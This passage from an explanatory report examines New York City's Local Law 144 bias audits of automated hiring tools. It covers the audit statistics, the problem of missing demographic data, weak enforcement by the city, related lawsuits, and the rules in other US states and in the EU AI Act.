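Much of the difference between the studies comes from what was counted in each. A full audit has about 20 ratios, because it covers each sex, each racial group and each combination. If one ratio in 43 is low, as in the first study, and the low ones are spread randomly across audits, about 38% of audits will contain at least one. The second sample was also larger and included a second year of audits. All of its low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four fifths of the White rate.

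These numbers may not reflect how the tools treat real applicants. In 16% of reports, the auditors used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. DCWP allows this when there are too few records, but sets no standard for the test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually differ little between groups, however the real tool scores applicants.

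Real records had a different weakness. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants did not state their race, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

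Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 known Black applicants and half of the White ones, an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 40 applicants did not state their race. The lower limit assumes that all 40 were Black and the tool rejected them all, which would make the Black selection rate 45 of 140 and the ratio 0.64. The upper limit assumes that all 40 were Black and the tool selected them all, which would make the rate 85 of 140 and the ratio 1.21.

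On these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8, though Gerchick and colleagues do not think it likely that all the missing applicants belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. DCWP forbids auditors from filling the gap by guessing people's race from their names. The ban avoids the errors that such guesses introduce, but an employer that never asks about race can then use test data instead.

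An employer may also rely on an audit that pools its records with those of other companies, even if they used the tool for different kinds of jobs. A company using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. As the pymetrics records showed, a vendor can pass when results are pooled even though many individual positions fail. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by the vendor HireVue appeared to share some of the same underlying results. Readers could not find out how JetBlue's own applicants had fared.

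Some auditors did not follow the basic formula. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which the formula cannot produce. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. Audits are supposed to be annual, but the researchers found 2024 counterparts for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new report at the old report's web address, which erased the earlier results.

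### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and in June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that it had received few. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task when the law passed, and would continue with an "education-first approach".

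A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but someone whose employer failed to send a notice, which is one of the violations, would seldom know that a tool was used.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and according to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main points.

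The department had also examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which may have involved the same company. They involved issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The department had written a workbook for investigations and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it had made little use of either.

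The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Employers that had posted nothing were not on the lists, so the department was checking the paperwork only of companies that had at least tried to comply.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have investigated without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to do so, while the Comptroller concluded that it does have that power. The Comptroller is probably right, since the department defended its approach by citing limited resources, not a limit on its powers.

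The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and record complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether audits are annual, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. The main weakness therefore remains, because better complaint handling does little about violations that applicants cannot detect.

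WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought a more aggressive approach from his previous job at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's other priorities include personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so investigators have to divide their time between these and hiring software.

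### Why an employer might hide a bad audit

New York City's penalty schedule sets a fine of $375 for a first violation, rising to $1,500 for a third. Each day can count as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. If an employer publishes a bad impact ratio, however, an applicant or a federal agency could use it as evidence of discrimination. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Because the city's enforcement is lax, a lawyer could reasonably advise a client that not publishing is cheaper.

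Some evidence suggests that employers took this view. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers asked why, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. But more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found contain a low ratio, so many employers did publish unflattering results.

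The federal risk has since shrunk, because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Employers now have less reason to hide a bad result from the government, but also less reason to correct it. Applicants can still sue over disparate impact themselves under federal employment law, which an executive order cannot repeal.

States can also set their own rules. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer in New York State can be liable if an AI system has a discriminatory impact, unless the employer can prove a business need. A published audit could help an applicant start such a case.

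The most closely watched lawsuit is against a vendor, the software company Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in a federal court in California after more than 100 employers that used its system had turned him down. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If the agent theory succeeds, companies that build the models could be held liable, whereas Local Law 144 does not regulate them. An audit under Local Law 144 would be of little use for the age claim, because the law does not require audits to cover age.

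### States that regulate the outcome

Other states have mostly put less emphasis on audits. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), they require notices about AI and prohibit employers from using it in a discriminatory way or using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. An Illinois employer can comply without hiring an auditor, but is responsible for what the software does.

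California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, do not require a bias audit, but if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to look for bias and act on what they find, whereas Local Law 144 rewards neither. This incentive works only if people bring cases, and applicants in California have the same difficulty as those in New York in knowing that software was involved. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes employers there as facing "an increasingly complex compliance landscape".

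In 2024, Colorado passed a broader act that would require developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on both developers and users of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. Developers must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. New York, by contrast, does not require anyone to examine how the developer built the model. The AI Act sets no numerical limit like the four-fifths rule, so developers have to decide which gaps between groups matter.

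The AI Act also addresses the missing data that spoiled so many of New York's audits. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information, such as ethnic origin or health, but the Act lets developers of high-risk systems process it when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity, so some data may remain missing.

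Some users must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, who will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool is exempt. Amsterdam would have had to assess Smart Check under this rule. It did a human rights assessment anyway, but the assessment did not reveal how the model would behave in the pilot.

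The Act does not require organisations to consult the people affected, though its preamble suggests that they could involve those people's representatives in the assessment. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but informing is the lowest rung that Arnstein counted as tokenism. The Act would give a body like Amsterdam's Participation Council no new power to stop a project.

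Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare. On either timetable, it is too early for compliance studies like those in New York.

### Whether mandatory audits are worth having

Supporters of Local Law 144 hoped that applicants would use the published audit results to avoid biased employers, and that employers would then demand fairer tools. But trained students could rarely find an audit, and none of the reports they did find explained the numbers well enough to guide a decision. Even a clear report would not let applicants compare a tool with human recruiters, whose bias employers do not have to measure.

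Wright and colleagues think the law is more likely to work inside companies, by making employers consider what their software does and whether they need it. The company that avoided such tools in New York fits this account. Nobody knows whether its applicants are better off, because people now make the decisions and no one has audited them.

The complaint that the audits are too narrow is well supported. They cover race and sex but leave out age and disability, which feature in the Workday case, and the auditor can exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the students' sample, this removed 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Small numbers make ratios unreliable, but an auditor could still publish the counts with a warning, and someone could combine them over several years.

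Cost is a fair concern for small employers, and the city addresses it by allowing pooled audits. The 18 employers with audits in the students' sample had only 13 different reports among them. Employers pay less for a shared report, but partly because they get less information from it about their own decisions.

Critics who expected the audits to be a formality have some evidence: some audits were based on random numbers, and one auditor's published audits never recorded a failure of any kind. But that evidence is mainly a reason to improve the rules. The city could ban invented scores, require separate results for each type of job, and collect every report in one public repository. Gerchick and colleagues recommend such a repository, which would have saved them hundreds of hours.

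The objection that publishing audit results discourages employers from looking for bias is harder to answer. A legislature could protect employers from lawsuits based on their own audits, but applicants who had suffered discrimination would then lose useful evidence. It could instead set a minimum impact ratio, as Wright and colleagues also suggest. That would give employers a reason to fix a biased tool, but it would also increase their incentive to claim that the law doesn't cover it.

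No study has measured whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. The published ratios cannot show this because employers chose which tools to count as covered and which audits to post, and no comparable figures exist from before the law. The pymetrics records end in December 2022, about six months before enforcement began. Similar records from later years could at least show whether the gaps shrank faster at New York employers than elsewhere. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how these tools affect employees, but the study's value will depend largely on whether vendors and employers provide such records.

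The most useful change would be to broaden the law's definition of the systems it covers. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however much weight the employer claims to give it. More employers would need audits, including some whose software has little influence. But a missing report from a company known to use such software would then be a violation, and the department could act on it without waiting for a complaint.
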